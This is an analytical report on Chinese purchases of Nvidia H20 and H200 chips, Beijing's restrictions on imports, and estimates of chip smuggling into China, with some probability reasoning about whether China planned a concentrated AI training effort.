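- 25 February: Reuters' *Nvidia's H20 chip orders jump as Chinese firms adopt DeepSeek's AI models* reported that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had significantly increased their orders. It gave no quantities.
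- March: Reuters' *China's H3C warns of Nvidia AI chip shortage amid surging demand* described a notice to clients from H3C, one of China's largest server makers. It warned that H20 stocks were nearly gone and that supply after 20 April was uncertain.
- 2 April: The Information published the $16 billion figure.
- 9 April: the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. Nvidia made this public in the middle of the month.

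After Reuters published its article, H3C said that no part of the company had issued the notice. The shortage was probably still real, because a distributor of AI servers separately told Reuters that H20s were scarce and that chips promised to one buyer had gone to others at higher prices. H3C also had a reason to disown the notice, which said that customers who brought in higher profits would get the chips first.

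Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told investors on the company's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that the government had allowed no grace period for the April rule. That left no time for a last-minute rush like the one for Samsung's memory in December 2024, so any stockpiling had to come before the announcement.

### Fast memory and slow arithmetic

The H20 is much slower than an H100 at arithmetic, but its memory is slightly faster. The H20's arithmetic speeds come from IFP and its memory figures from Guru3D, a hardware site. The H100 figures come from SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM*.

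| | H20 | H100 | H20 ÷ H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second | 296 trillion | 1,979 trillion | 0.15 |
| 16-bit operations per second | 148 trillion | 989 trillion | 0.15 |
| Memory bandwidth (bytes per second) | 4.0 trillion | 3.35 trillion | 1.19 |
| Memory capacity | 96 GB | 80 GB | 1.2 |

The October 2023 rule limited arithmetic speed but not memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor. In ChinaTalk's *H20 Drama*, the researcher Lennart Heim explained that Nvidia had therefore pushed the bandwidth as high as it could. The H20 also kept the H100's full-speed link to the other chips in its server. The April 2025 requirement covers the H20 and any other chip that matches its memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two, according to Nvidia's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2025).

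Bandwidth matters for inference because a model generates its answer one token at a time, and the chip must read the active parameters from memory for each token. When the chip works on a single answer, it does only about two operations with each parameter it reads. It finishes this arithmetic long before the next parameters arrive, so memory bandwidth limits the speed, and the H20 is about 19% faster than the H100.

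Operators usually work on a batch of answers at once, which adds arithmetic but little reading, because one reading of the parameters serves the whole batch. If each parameter takes up one byte, the H20's processor becomes the bottleneck at about 37 simultaneous answers (296 divided by twice 4.0). The H100 overtakes it at about 44, and from about 300 it is nearly seven times as fast. In practice the H100 overtakes the H20 at a larger batch size, especially for long answers, because each chip must also reread stored results for the earlier part of each answer, and most of these can't be shared between answers.

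The H20's reputation as an inference chip comes largely from one early claim. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) wrote in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* that the H20 was over 20% faster than the H100 at running language models. The H20 had not yet entered mass production, and the figure is close to the ratio of the two chips' memory bandwidths. IFP cited the claim in 2025 to argue for a ban. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* gave a similar 20% advantage in peak speed, and 25% less delay between tokens when batches are small. Neither figure is a reliable guide to performance in a busy service with large batches.

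### The wave in two units

At $12,000 to $15,000 a chip, $16 billion buys 1.1 to 1.3 million H20s. That equals 160,000 to 200,000 H100s in arithmetic performance, which is all that H100-equivalents count, but 1.3 to 1.6 million H100s in memory bandwidth. The second figure is eight times the first, so an analyst has to decide what the chips are for before judging the size of the purchase.

IFP's comparison with Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, shows how much this can matter. IFP described the Chinese orders as over six times the size of Colossus, which then had 200,000 chips. That is correct by number of chips, but Colossus used H100s, as IFP acknowledged in a footnote. The Chinese orders together had at most about the same arithmetic capacity as Colossus, but six to eight times its memory bandwidth.

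China imported almost $18 billion of H20s before the ban, which Epoch AI estimates at about 220,000 H100e. The companies had therefore ordered nearly as much in one quarter as China received over the chip's entire period of sale. The two figures overlap, because the $18 billion includes the orders from that quarter that were delivered.

### What Nvidia delivered

That part was less than a third. Nvidia (2025) reported these figures in May, in its results for the quarter from 27 January to 27 April:

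| H20 sales | Amount |
|---|---|
| Completed before the 9 April requirement | $4.6 billion |
| Blocked during the rest of the quarter | $2.5 billion |
| Expected loss in the following quarter | $8.0 billion |
| Total | $15.1 billion |

The total is close to the $16 billion that The Information reported, citing two unnamed people, and makes that figure more credible. But the comparison is rough, because some of the $4.6 billion probably came from orders placed in 2024, and the $8 billion is a forecast that may include sales Nvidia expected but had no orders for.

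Nvidia also took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and for supplies it had committed to buy. Kress tied this to orders received before 9 April. The charge should not be added to the lost sales, because it measures what Nvidia paid or owed for the goods, not what customers would have paid. It equals 43% of the $10.5 billion of blocked and expected sales, which is a believable ratio of costs to sales. The charge is also good evidence that the orders were serious, since a supplier is unlikely to commit billions of dollars to a chip for one market in response to casual enquiries.

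The completed sales would cover about 310,000 to 380,000 chips, or 46,000 to 57,000 H100e. Treating the $16 billion as deliveries would have overstated them by a factor of about 3.5.

### Three explanations

Reuters's sources explained the orders by demand for inference, while The Information's report linked them to the expected ban. An analyst watching for a concentrated training effort would add a third possibility, that someone was collecting chips for a very large run. Each explanation predicts something different:

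| | Inference | Buying ahead of a ban | A large training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers | Many, including small firms | Anyone who fears losing supply | One company, or several working together |
| Chip type | Fast memory | Whatever the ban would cover | Fast arithmetic |
| Timing | After a popular model appears | After rumours of a ban | When a data centre is nearly ready |
| Later use | Many services, soon after delivery | Storage, then gradual use | One large cluster |

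The buyers fit the inference explanation well. A source at a large server maker told Reuters that smaller companies in fields such as healthcare and education were buying servers that came with H20s and DeepSeek's models. Previously, only wealthy financial and telecoms firms had bought AI servers. Companies that buy a server with a model already on it presumably want to use that model. Among the larger companies, Tencent was about to test DeepSeek's models in its messaging app WeChat, and all three named buyers rent computing power to other firms.

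The H20 also suited R1. Like DeepSeek-V3, R1 has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. A server with eight H20s has 768 gigabytes of memory and can hold the whole model, while a server with eight H100s has only 640 gigabytes and cannot.

The timing also fits, but demand for the H20 began before the jump in orders. heise's *Nvidia faces billions in costs due to new US rules* reports that Chinese companies at first rejected Nvidia's export chips. They had overcome this reluctance well before R1, since about a million H20s shipped in 2024.

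**Buying ahead of a ban.** The rumour of new curbs and the release of R1 came in the same month, and either would be expected to lead to more orders, scarcity and rising prices, so none of these shows which one caused the buying. Reuters' six sources credited DeepSeek, though Reuters acknowledged that the threat of controls could be a factor. The sources may have had reasons to prefer the DeepSeek explanation, because talk of a rush to beat a ban could have encouraged Washington to act sooner.

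Later articles made the causes sound more certain. Nolan (2025), in *Nvidia gets a boost from China's DeepSeek ahead of earnings*, said the Reuters report attributed the boom mainly to DeepSeek and not to fear of regulation. The Standard's *Nvidia discloses more China risks but CEO praises Trump* described the $4.6 billion of sales as stockpiling before the curbs. Both covered the same few months of buying, and neither had new evidence of what the buyers intended.

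Nvidia earned a little over $12 billion from the H20 in 2024, or about $3 billion a quarter. If Chinese demand had grown at the worldwide rate of 2.5 times a year, it would have reached about $7.5 billion a quarter in 2025. Nvidia seems to have planned for about that much, with $7.1 billion in sales expected in the quarter of the ban and roughly $8 billion in the next. By this rough estimate, the $16 billion in orders would equal about two quarters of demand at an ordinary growth rate, ordered all at once.

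The companies may have ordered so far ahead because they feared a ban, but ordering early may also be normal practice. Nvidia warns in its quarterly report that the wait for some of its own supplies has exceeded 12 months, so customers have good reason to order early. A shortage can also inflate orders, because a buyer who expects to receive only half of its order may order twice as much as it needs. The $16 billion could therefore overstate what the companies wanted, even if every order was genuine.

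The most likely explanation combines the two. Companies had a use for more inference chips because of DeepSeek, and the threat of a ban gave them a reason to order immediately.

The evidence for **a large training run** is much weaker. The three named buyers compete with one another, and nothing in either report suggests that they planned to pool their chips. But nobody has published how the orders were divided. If one company had placed half of them, it would have been due to receive 80,000 to 100,000 H100e, enough for a run of about 3×10²⁶ operations in 100 days.

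At 35% utilisation, the ordered chips could have performed 5–6×10²⁶ operations in that time, about as many as Grok 4's training run used. A Chinese training project on this scale would therefore have been physically possible if all the chips had arrived. The chips that did arrive could have performed about 1.5×10²⁶ operations.

The H20 would have been an expensive chip for a concentrated training run. Matching the arithmetic of one H100 takes six or seven H20s, which cost $80,000 to $100,000 in total, while a smuggled H100 cost perhaps $50,000 even with the grey-market markup. The organisers would also have had to connect the extra chips. Huawei's Ascend 910C does about five times as much arithmetic as an H20, so a government planning a training run would have had reason to consider it first.

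The choice of chip is still only moderate evidence against a training run, because buyers had few alternatives. The H20 was the most advanced AI chip a Chinese company could legally buy. Smugglers could not have quickly supplied hundreds of thousands of H100s, and Huawei's output was limited. If an analyst thinks a training project is half as likely as an inference business to order H20s, learning that the orders are for H20s should lower their estimated probability of a training project from 10% to about 5%.

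### Tencent and the supercomputer rule

Chinese companies had probably already trained models on H20s. IFP cites Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, which took about 3.5×10²⁴ operations to train, roughly as many as DeepSeek-V3. Tencent's published code mentions H20s, although its instructions cover only fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. IFP also cites an independent analysis that supports the claim that H20s were used.

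A US rule bars exporters from supplying chips for a "supercomputer" in China, defined as a system that can perform 200 million billion single-precision operations per second within 41,600 cubic feet. IFP calculated that about 2,700 H20s would reach this speed and easily fit in that space. To stay below the limit, the buyers would have had to divide their 1.3 million chips among nearly 500 clusters. With fewer than 2,700 chips, Tencent would have needed four to nine months to train Hunyuan-Large, so IFP thought Tencent had very likely used more.

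The argument about the new orders is convincing, because no company would willingly build 500 small clusters. The argument about Tencent depends on how one counts single-precision operations. IFP used the H20's speed in TF32, a shorter number format that Nvidia offers as a faster substitute for full 32-bit numbers. At the full 32-bit speed, which IFP also lists, the limit rises to about 4,500 chips. Tencent could then have trained the model within the limit in two to five months, which is much less suspicious.

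Exceeding either version of the limit is weak evidence of a concentrated effort. A cluster of 2,700 H20s has the arithmetic capacity of about 400 H100s, a fifth of the capacity of the cluster that trained DeepSeek-V3. The buyers could have broken the supercomputer rule many times without preparing an unusually large training run.

### Can inference chips strengthen training?

Inference and training have become harder to distinguish since developers began to rely on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error. The model writes many attempts at a problem, such as a math question with a known answer. A program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model's parameters to make the successful ones more likely. Writing the attempts is inference, and it can take a large part of the computing time.

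IFP therefore argued that H20s mattered strategically even if Chinese companies used them only for inference. H20s could generate the attempts that a model learns from, or produce artificial text for training other models, while faster chips adjusted the parameters. After training, H20s could let a reasoning model work longer on each problem, which often improves its answers.

How much this helps depends on the size of the batches. Suppose a developer has 10,000 H100s that spend 80% of their time writing attempts. If memory is the bottleneck, about 6,700 H20s could take over this work and free 8,000 H100s. They would cost $80 million to $100 million, less than 1% of the $16 billion. If arithmetic is the bottleneck, the same work would need about 53,000 H20s. Large batches favour the H100, and developers have an incentive to use them here because no user is waiting for a quick reply. But reasoning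 models write very long attempts, which keeps the demands on memory high. The number of H20s needed is probably between these two figures.

IFP is therefore right that H20s can contribute to training, and an analyst can't dismiss a purchase as irrelevant to training just because the chips are designed for inference. But this doesn't make the buying wave evidence of a concentrated effort, since any company with users would want the same chips.

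Other opponents of the exports stressed different uses. Hausenloy (2025) argued in *Exporting H20 Chips to China Undermines America's AI Edge* that the chips would let China deploy AI on a massive scale. The Decoder reports that twenty former national security officials and experts wrote to the Commerce Department that the H20 was "a potent accelerator of China's frontier AI capabilities". They warned of autonomous weapons and surveillance, which are mostly uses of finished models. IFP added that Nvidia could not meet worldwide demand, so each H20 used manufacturing capacity that could have made a better chip for an American buyer.

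In *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports*, Leicht lays out one argument for selling the chips without fully endorsing it. On this argument, the original controls had a narrow aim, and banning inference chips shifts the focus to limiting how widely China can use AI, which might provoke it into erratic action. Jensen Huang argued on Nvidia's May earnings call that China would develop AI with or without American chips, and that keeping Nvidia out would strengthen its Chinese competitors. Huang had an obvious commercial interest in this view, but the point about competitors is serious. IFP replied that Huawei could not make enough chips to replace the H20, which was a reasonable judgement in 2025 given Huawei's shortage of high-bandwidth memory.

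If the aim is only to limit the largest training runs, the H20 was a minor concern, because it does arithmetic so slowly. It was a much greater concern if the aim is also to limit reinforcement learning or the number of people and machines that China's models can serve, because over a million H100s' worth of bandwidth would have made a large difference to both.

### What an analyst could have known in March 2025

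By the end of March, an analyst could have known about the H20's specifications, the estimate of a million shipped in 2024, and the rise in orders. Reuters had also reported possible curbs and signs of a shortage. The analyst could have judged from this that inference and fear of a ban were both more likely causes than a training run, but couldn't have estimated the wave's size because the only published account of the orders gave no numbers.

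The April news confused even people who followed the subject closely. On 9 April, the day the government told Nvidia about the licence requirement, NPR reported that the Trump administration had backed away from restricting the H20 after a dinner at Mar-a-Lago. Hausenloy's essay of 14 April still treated the restriction as abandoned. For several days, an outsider would have expected all $16 billion of chips to arrive, even though the government had already stopped the shipments.

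Nvidia's results on 28 May, seven weeks after deliveries stopped, established how much had been delivered. Fortune (2025) reported in August that Nvidia had sold no H20s to China in the following quarter, although Washington had begun to issue licences in July. This is weak evidence that the companies had stockpiled enough or that their need had never been urgent, because the quarter ended on 27 July and left licence holders little time to take delivery. Later sales figures are also hard to interpret, because Beijing discouraged H20 purchases.

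The later disclosures did not show where the delivered chips went. Nvidia has not published each buyer's share of the $4.6 billion, so an analyst can't tell from its accounts whether ByteDance, for example, received 20,000 H20s or 200,000, or whether it put them in one building.

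## Why did China then turn Nvidia chips away?

In July 2025 the United States agreed to license H20 sales to China again, but the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying the chip. In 2026 it blocked most of the faster H200s that the United States was willing to let Nvidia sell. This looks like evidence against a concentrated training effort, because a government in a hurry to do one very large training run should want the best chips it can get. The strength of this evidence depends on why the government refused the chips.

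### From the H20 to the H200

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to answer questions about whether the H20 had "backdoors", hidden functions that could let an outsider track a chip or shut it down. Nvidia denied that its chips had any. In August, officials urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work.

Nvidia left the H20 out of its next forecast, though Fortune reported that the company estimated it could ship $2–5 billion worth if "geopolitical" obstacles went away. The obstacles remained, and H20 sales came to about $50 million in the quarter to October 2025, about 1% of H20 sales in the quarter of the April ban. VectorShift, which publishes summaries of earnings calls, attributes the shortfall to geopolitics and stronger competition within China.

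The H200 was a bigger test of what Beijing wanted than the H20, because it does arithmetic nearly seven times as fast. In January 2026, just as the United States eased its licensing policy, Reuters reported that Chinese customs had told import agents that the H200 was not permitted. By May the United States had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. That month Colette Kress said that Nvidia had so far earned nothing from the H200 in China and did not know whether Beijing would allow any imports, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026).

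Beijing's position softened in July. The Information reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of the chip if they explained how many they needed and why. A source separately told the South China Morning Post that the government planned to let selected companies buy it (Feng, 2026, *Game-changer?*). The total might be less than 200,000 chips, which Zafar (2026), in *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban*, notes is under half of what Chinese companies had requested.

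The first sizeable deliveries followed in August. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), relaying a Financial Times report, said ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s. The United States had cleared them to buy up to 100,000 each, but Beijing wanted them to keep the chips outside the mainland.

### How many H200s arrived

Nobody has published a count of the H200s that reached the mainland, but the reported figures narrow the range.

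| Stage | Chips |
|---|---|
| American companies asked to sell | 3.4 million (including AMD chips) |
| The US government approved | Over 879,000 (including AMD chips) |
| Beijing might admit, as of July 2026 | Under 200,000 |
| In storage in Hong Kong, early November | About 600,000 |
| Delivered to large mainland companies | Perhaps 30,000–60,000 |

The last row is an inference. One of AsiaOne's sources said "several" major internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, and the range is based on reading "several" as three to six. Other sources mentioned small quantities that came through intermediaries but gave no number.

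Nvidia's accounts allow a rough check. It reported $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales in the quarter to 25 October, which equals 80,000 to 96,000 chips at $25,000 to $30,000 each. Some of those may have stayed in Hong Kong, so probably fewer than 100,000 reached the mainland through licensed routes.

The Hong Kong stock must have built up quickly, because the US official who told Congress in mid-July of "minimal exports" was counting Hong Kong as well as the mainland (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). In August Nvidia had about 500,000 H200s in inventory, mostly reserved for Chinese customers, according to now Finance's *中國傳准輝達H200晶片進口 字節騰訊各獲1萬枚*, a Hong Kong report on the same Financial Times article. If Nvidia moved these chips to Hong Kong without selling them, that would explain why its Chinese revenue was far too small for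 a stock of 600,000.

Since Nvidia halted its licensed shipments in November, Beijing has not been the only obstacle to imports. *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chair, Harvey Jones, spoke only of "national security dynamics" that were changing the company's market, which could refer to either the US or the Chinese government. An analyst therefore can't treat low imports after 17 November as a sign of what Beijing wants.

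### What the refused chips could have done

The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong could perform about 1.8×10²⁷ operations in 100 days at 35% utilisation, nearly twice as many as the 10²⁷-operation run would need. Matching them would take about 790,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs, most of the number Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026. The H200 also works with Nvidia's software, which makes it especially useful for training. A government racing to complete a very large run would need a good reason to leave these chips in storage.

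The chips that did arrive could do much less. If the buyers pooled 50,000 H200s, the chips could perform about 1.5×10²⁶ operations in 100 days. But the government let rival companies have about 10,000 each, whereas an organiser of one large run would have wanted to supply a single developer. Each company's batch could still train a good model, since in 100 days it could perform about nine times as many operations as DeepSeek-V3's pre-training took.

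The companies wanted more chips than they could get, so lack of demand can't explain the low imports. AsiaOne reports that by the end of October sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price of a year earlier. The government was holding back imports that would have lowered the price.

### Why Beijing might refuse them

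Chinese officials have not publicly explained the H200 restrictions. Asked about the July plan, an embassy spokesperson said only that China's position was consistent and that it opposed the politicisation of technology and trade. Observers have to infer the government's motives from what it allowed and blocked.

The best-supported explanation is that Beijing wants to protect demand for chips from Huawei and other Chinese makers. Companies had to explain why a Chinese chip would not meet their needs. According to AsiaOne, the government was willing to allow H200s for training but wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for inference, which is easier to move to a new type of chip. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state economic planner, had to approve each purchase, which suggests that industrial policy mattered at least as much as security.

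A serious objection to this explanation is that imported H200s would not take many sales from Huawei this year if it can already sell every chip it makes, as its shortage of high-bandwidth memory suggests. But Beijing may be thinking further ahead. Companies that can buy plenty of Nvidia chips have little reason to rewrite their software for Huawei's, and Chinese manufacturers will hesitate to build factories if a change in American policy could flood the market with imports. The analysts Feng quotes described the July plan as a temporary way to ease a shortage of training chips while domestic manufacturers catch up.

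Security fears probably also played some part. The regulator raised them before the United States offered the H200, and American lawmakers had proposed requiring location tracking on exported chips. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the Senate that Nvidia had since deployed a technology called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling. This would hardly reassure a Chinese official worried about American monitoring, though it doesn't show that H200s contain a backdoor.

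Security is less convincing as the main reason, because it doesn't explain how the government rationed the chips. Regulators told companies they could use H200s in Hong Kong, where a backdoor would endanger their models just as much. If the chips were too risky to use, 10,000 of them at ByteDance would be a problem too. A ban on using them in government systems would address the risk more directly than a limit on the total number.

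Another order could count against both explanations. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, with a combined list price of over $35 billion. The RTX Pro 5500 is a less powerful Nvidia graphics card that meets the export rules. Beijing may refuse these cards too, but if it lets them in, it can't be very worried about American hardware in general, or determined to reserve inference for Chinese chips.

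Refusing chips could also be a bargaining tactic. Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had discussed Chinese purchases of American chips at their October 2025 summit, according to ABC News, and Washington offered the H200 within two months. China had asked for looser controls on high-bandwidth memory, which would help Huawei make its own chips. Beijing might hope to get a better offer by showing little interest in the H200. *What China's rumored limited reopening to Nvidia's H200 implies* (Hsiao, 2026) connected the July plan both to American leverage over exports and to China's drive for self-reliance. However, the evidence for bargaining is mostly timing, and nobody has reported that Beijing offered to admit H200s in return for anything.

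A fourth possibility is that China had enough computing power from other sources. Smuggled chips and data centres abroad both add to Chinese companies' supply. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reported that Jensen Huang admitted, after 11 hours of questioning by Congress, that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China. But a threefold rise in the price of H200 servers is hard to reconcile with a plentiful supply. More plausibly, the government thought the other sources were enough for its most important projects, even though companies wanted more. That would make refusing Nvidia's chips less damaging, but it wouldn't be a reason to refuse them.

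These explanations can all be partly true. Protecting domestic chipmakers fits the details of the policy best, and the other three could have made officials more willing to go without Nvidia's chips.

### How far the refusals count against a concentrated effort

The refusals are strong evidence against a hurried effort that depends on the best available chips. They are much weaker evidence against a patient effort that uses Chinese chips, because a government that planned to do its largest training run on Huawei hardware would have the same reasons to protect Huawei as a government with no such plan.

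Secrecy is another possible reason. To sell H200s under licence, Nvidia has to tell the US government who is buying them and how many, so organisers who wanted to surprise Washington might turn them away and use domestic or smuggled chips instead.

The effect of separating the two kinds of effort can be worked out with illustrative numbers. An analyst begins with a 10% probability of a concentrated effort, divided equally between a hurried one and a patient or secret one:

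| Hypothesis | Before | Chance that Beijing would refuse most H200s | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried effort using the best chips | 5% | 10% | 0.7% |
| Patient or secret effort using other chips | 5% | 80% | 5.9% |
| No concentrated effort | 90% | 70% | 93.3% |

Each "after" figure is the prior probability multiplied by the chance of refusal, then divided by the sum of the three products. The total probability of a concentrated effort falls from 10% to about 6.7%, nearly all of it for a patient or secret effort. An analyst who assumed that any concentrated effort would be hurried would have lowered the probability to about 1.6%.

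The gradual easing barely changes this. By favouring training over inference, the government showed that it cared about the country's ability to make advanced models. But it would also care about this if it only wanted several Chinese companies to keep up with their American competitors, and dividing the chips among rivals fits that aim better than it fits a concentrated effort.

### Falling imports and growing capacity

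A country's computing capacity depends on all the chips it has, not only those it imported recently. If imports fell to zero tomorrow, China would still have about 2 million H100e, less whatever wore out, and its capacity would grow as long as other sources added more than it lost.

After the H20 ban, Nvidia's H20 sales fell from 46,000–57,000 H100e in the quarter to April 2025 to about 500–600 H100e in the quarter to October. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2025 output averaged about 130,000 H100e a quarter, and Bernstein's lower forecast is nearly 100,000. Huawei was therefore adding roughly twice as much arithmetic capacity in an average quarter as H20 sales had in their last unrestricted quarter. An analyst who followed only Nvidia's sales would have seen Chinese purchases almost disappear and missed the year's rapid growth.

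The H200s in Hong Kong are an even clearer case, because Chinese companies may use them without bringing them into the mainland. The main obstacle is practical, since Hong Kong has too few data centres and companies worry about its power supply, according to now Finance. At up to 700 watts each, 600,000 H200s would draw about 420 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers or the cooling.

If Beijing gave permission and the owners agreed to sell, trucks could carry the existing stock, enough chips for about 75,000 servers, across the border far faster than replacements could be made. Nvidia's decision to stop shipments may prevent this, especially if it still owns most of the chips. But a sale of the whole stock to one buyer with a finished data centre would be much stronger evidence for a concentrated effort than the refusals so far have been against one.

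## How many chips are smuggled, and how is that estimated?

Chinese companies that can't get enough Nvidia chips through licensed sales can buy smuggled ones. In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 had the computing power of about 660,000 H100s, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is twice what a 100-day training run of 10²⁷ operations would need. If the true figure were at the top of the interval, most of the AI computing power in China would have arrived in breach of US export controls.

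Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch AI made one estimate from reports of chips leaving legitimate supply chains outside China and another from sales on China's grey market. Every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then be sold on the grey market, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

### The known cases

Epoch AI listed 12 alleged diversions from 2024 and 2025, which it found in indictments and investigative journalism. Together they involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up almost 90% of the computing power:

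| Case | Chips | H100e | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 80,000 | 141,000 | One guilty plea, one trial pending, one defendant yet to appear |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 | Under criminal investigation; the company denies wrongdoing |
| Ten smaller cases | 27,000 | 30,000 | Varies; one plea deal covers 1,776 H100s |

Supermicro is an American company that builds AI servers. The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* (March 2026) alleges that three people associated with Supermicro directed a Southeast Asian company to buy about $2.5 billion of its servers in 2024 and 2025, and that huge numbers of those servers then went to China.

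The Southeast Asian company bought $2.5 billion worth of servers, but not all of them necessarily reached China. The department gives a figure for the diverted servers only for a few weeks in April and May 2025, when it says at least $510 million worth went to China. Prosecutors also allege that most of the servers ended up there, so Epoch AI assumed a total between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion.

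One of the three, a contractor named Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Supermicro's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw has pleaded not guilty and that the third defendant, Ruei-Tsang Chang, has not appeared in court. Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027, according to Fortune (2026). Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it doesn't show how many servers reached China or whether Liaw took part.

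Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro itself, and the company says it is cooperating with them. *Supermicro promised a new CFO in December 2024* (Gerut, 2026) reports that an internal investigation found no evidence that current senior managers knew about the scheme.

### Megaspeed's missing chips

The Megaspeed case is weaker because Epoch AI's figure of 50,000 is the difference between two counts. Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out computing power, mostly from data centres elsewhere in Southeast Asia. According to press reports quoted by Epoch AI, it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

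The missing chips might have gone to China, but some could have been in transit, in storage or at a site Nvidia didn't visit. Any that arrived after Nvidia finished its count would also look missing. Epoch AI allowed for this by assuming that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 reached China. It also thinks Megaspeed is not the Southeast Asian company in the Supermicro indictment. If they were the same, the two largest entries on its list could include some of the same chips.

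Megaspeed's history gives some grounds for suspicion. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, notes that the company had no customers and only $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023, yet later bought billions of dollars' worth of chips with outside financing and a commitment from Alibaba. It could have been a smuggling front, or a company that planned to rent chips to Alibaba in Malaysia, which US rules generally allowed at the time.

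Several governments have acted against Megaspeed or investigated it, but none has publicly established that it diverted chips. The US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion without stating that any took place. According to Faisal's *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (2026), the Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation.

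Singapore's police have been investigating since February 2025 whether servers declared as bound for Malaysia went somewhere else. They can't rely on the companies' declarations and need records from the countries where the servers started and ended up, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). The police found insufficient evidence that Huang, Megaspeed's chief executive when the inquiry began, had committed an offence over the declarations, but warned her for giving them inaccurate information. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six people other than Huang.

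### From known cases to a total

The list leaves out smuggling that nobody has discovered, so Epoch AI divided the known amount by an assumed detection rate. It first reduced the known amount, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. A simplified version of the calculation uses the middle of Epoch AI's ranges:

1. Count three quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all of the others. This gives about 191,000 H100e.
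2. Multiply by 80%, Epoch AI's central assumption for the accuracy of the allegations. This leaves about 153,000.
3. Divide by the detection rate.

| Share of smuggling detected | Total smuggled (H100e) | 100-day runs of 10²⁷ operations it could supply |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 | 4.6 |
| 25% | 610,000 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 310,000 | 0.9 |
| 80% | 190,000 | 0.6 |

Epoch AI used a median detection rate of 25%. Its simulation gives a median of about 530,000 H100e for this route, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Changing only the detection rate, as in the table, produces nearly the same range, so the other assumptions affect the estimate much less.

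Epoch AI based the 25% figure on estimates that the authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. It argued that chip smuggling is easier to detect than most illicit trade, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. That argument is reasonable, but nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI gives the top of its range as 80% in one place and 60% in another.

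A single detection rate for all cases may also be misleading, because a scheme worth billions of dollars is harder to hide than a suitcase of chips. If investigators find 80% of the smuggling done by operations as large as the two main cases, but only 10% of the rest, the total would be about 400,000 H100e, a third less than with a uniform 25% rate.

Sales over three months in 2025 provide a rough check on the detection rate. The Financial Times reported that smugglers sold over $1 billion of Nvidia chips in China between April and July, a period that includes the weeks when the $510 million of Supermicro servers allegedly went there. If the $1 billion included those servers, one prosecuted scheme supplied up to half of the reported sales, which would suggest a detection rate well above 25%. If it didn't, total sales were over $1.5 billion. Epoch AI could not tell how much the two figures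 overlapped.

More cases have emerged since the estimate. ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) reported in August that Taiwanese prosecutors had charged nine people, including one Nvidia employee and two Supermicro employees, over AI server exports to China. In the autumn, US prosecutors charged a California man with sending $300 million of AI servers to China, a case Constantin also mentions. It would be the third-largest case by value on Epoch AI's list.

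Adding such a case to the list and dividing by 25% again could overcount, because the 25% already allowed for cases that nobody had found by April 2026. As investigators uncover more of the smuggling from 2024 and 2025, the detection rate for those years rises, so the estimated total may not change.

### Counting the sellers

Epoch AI's second method multiplies the number of grey-market sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell restricted chips. Epoch AI assumed that 38 to 150 sellers each sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips in 2024.

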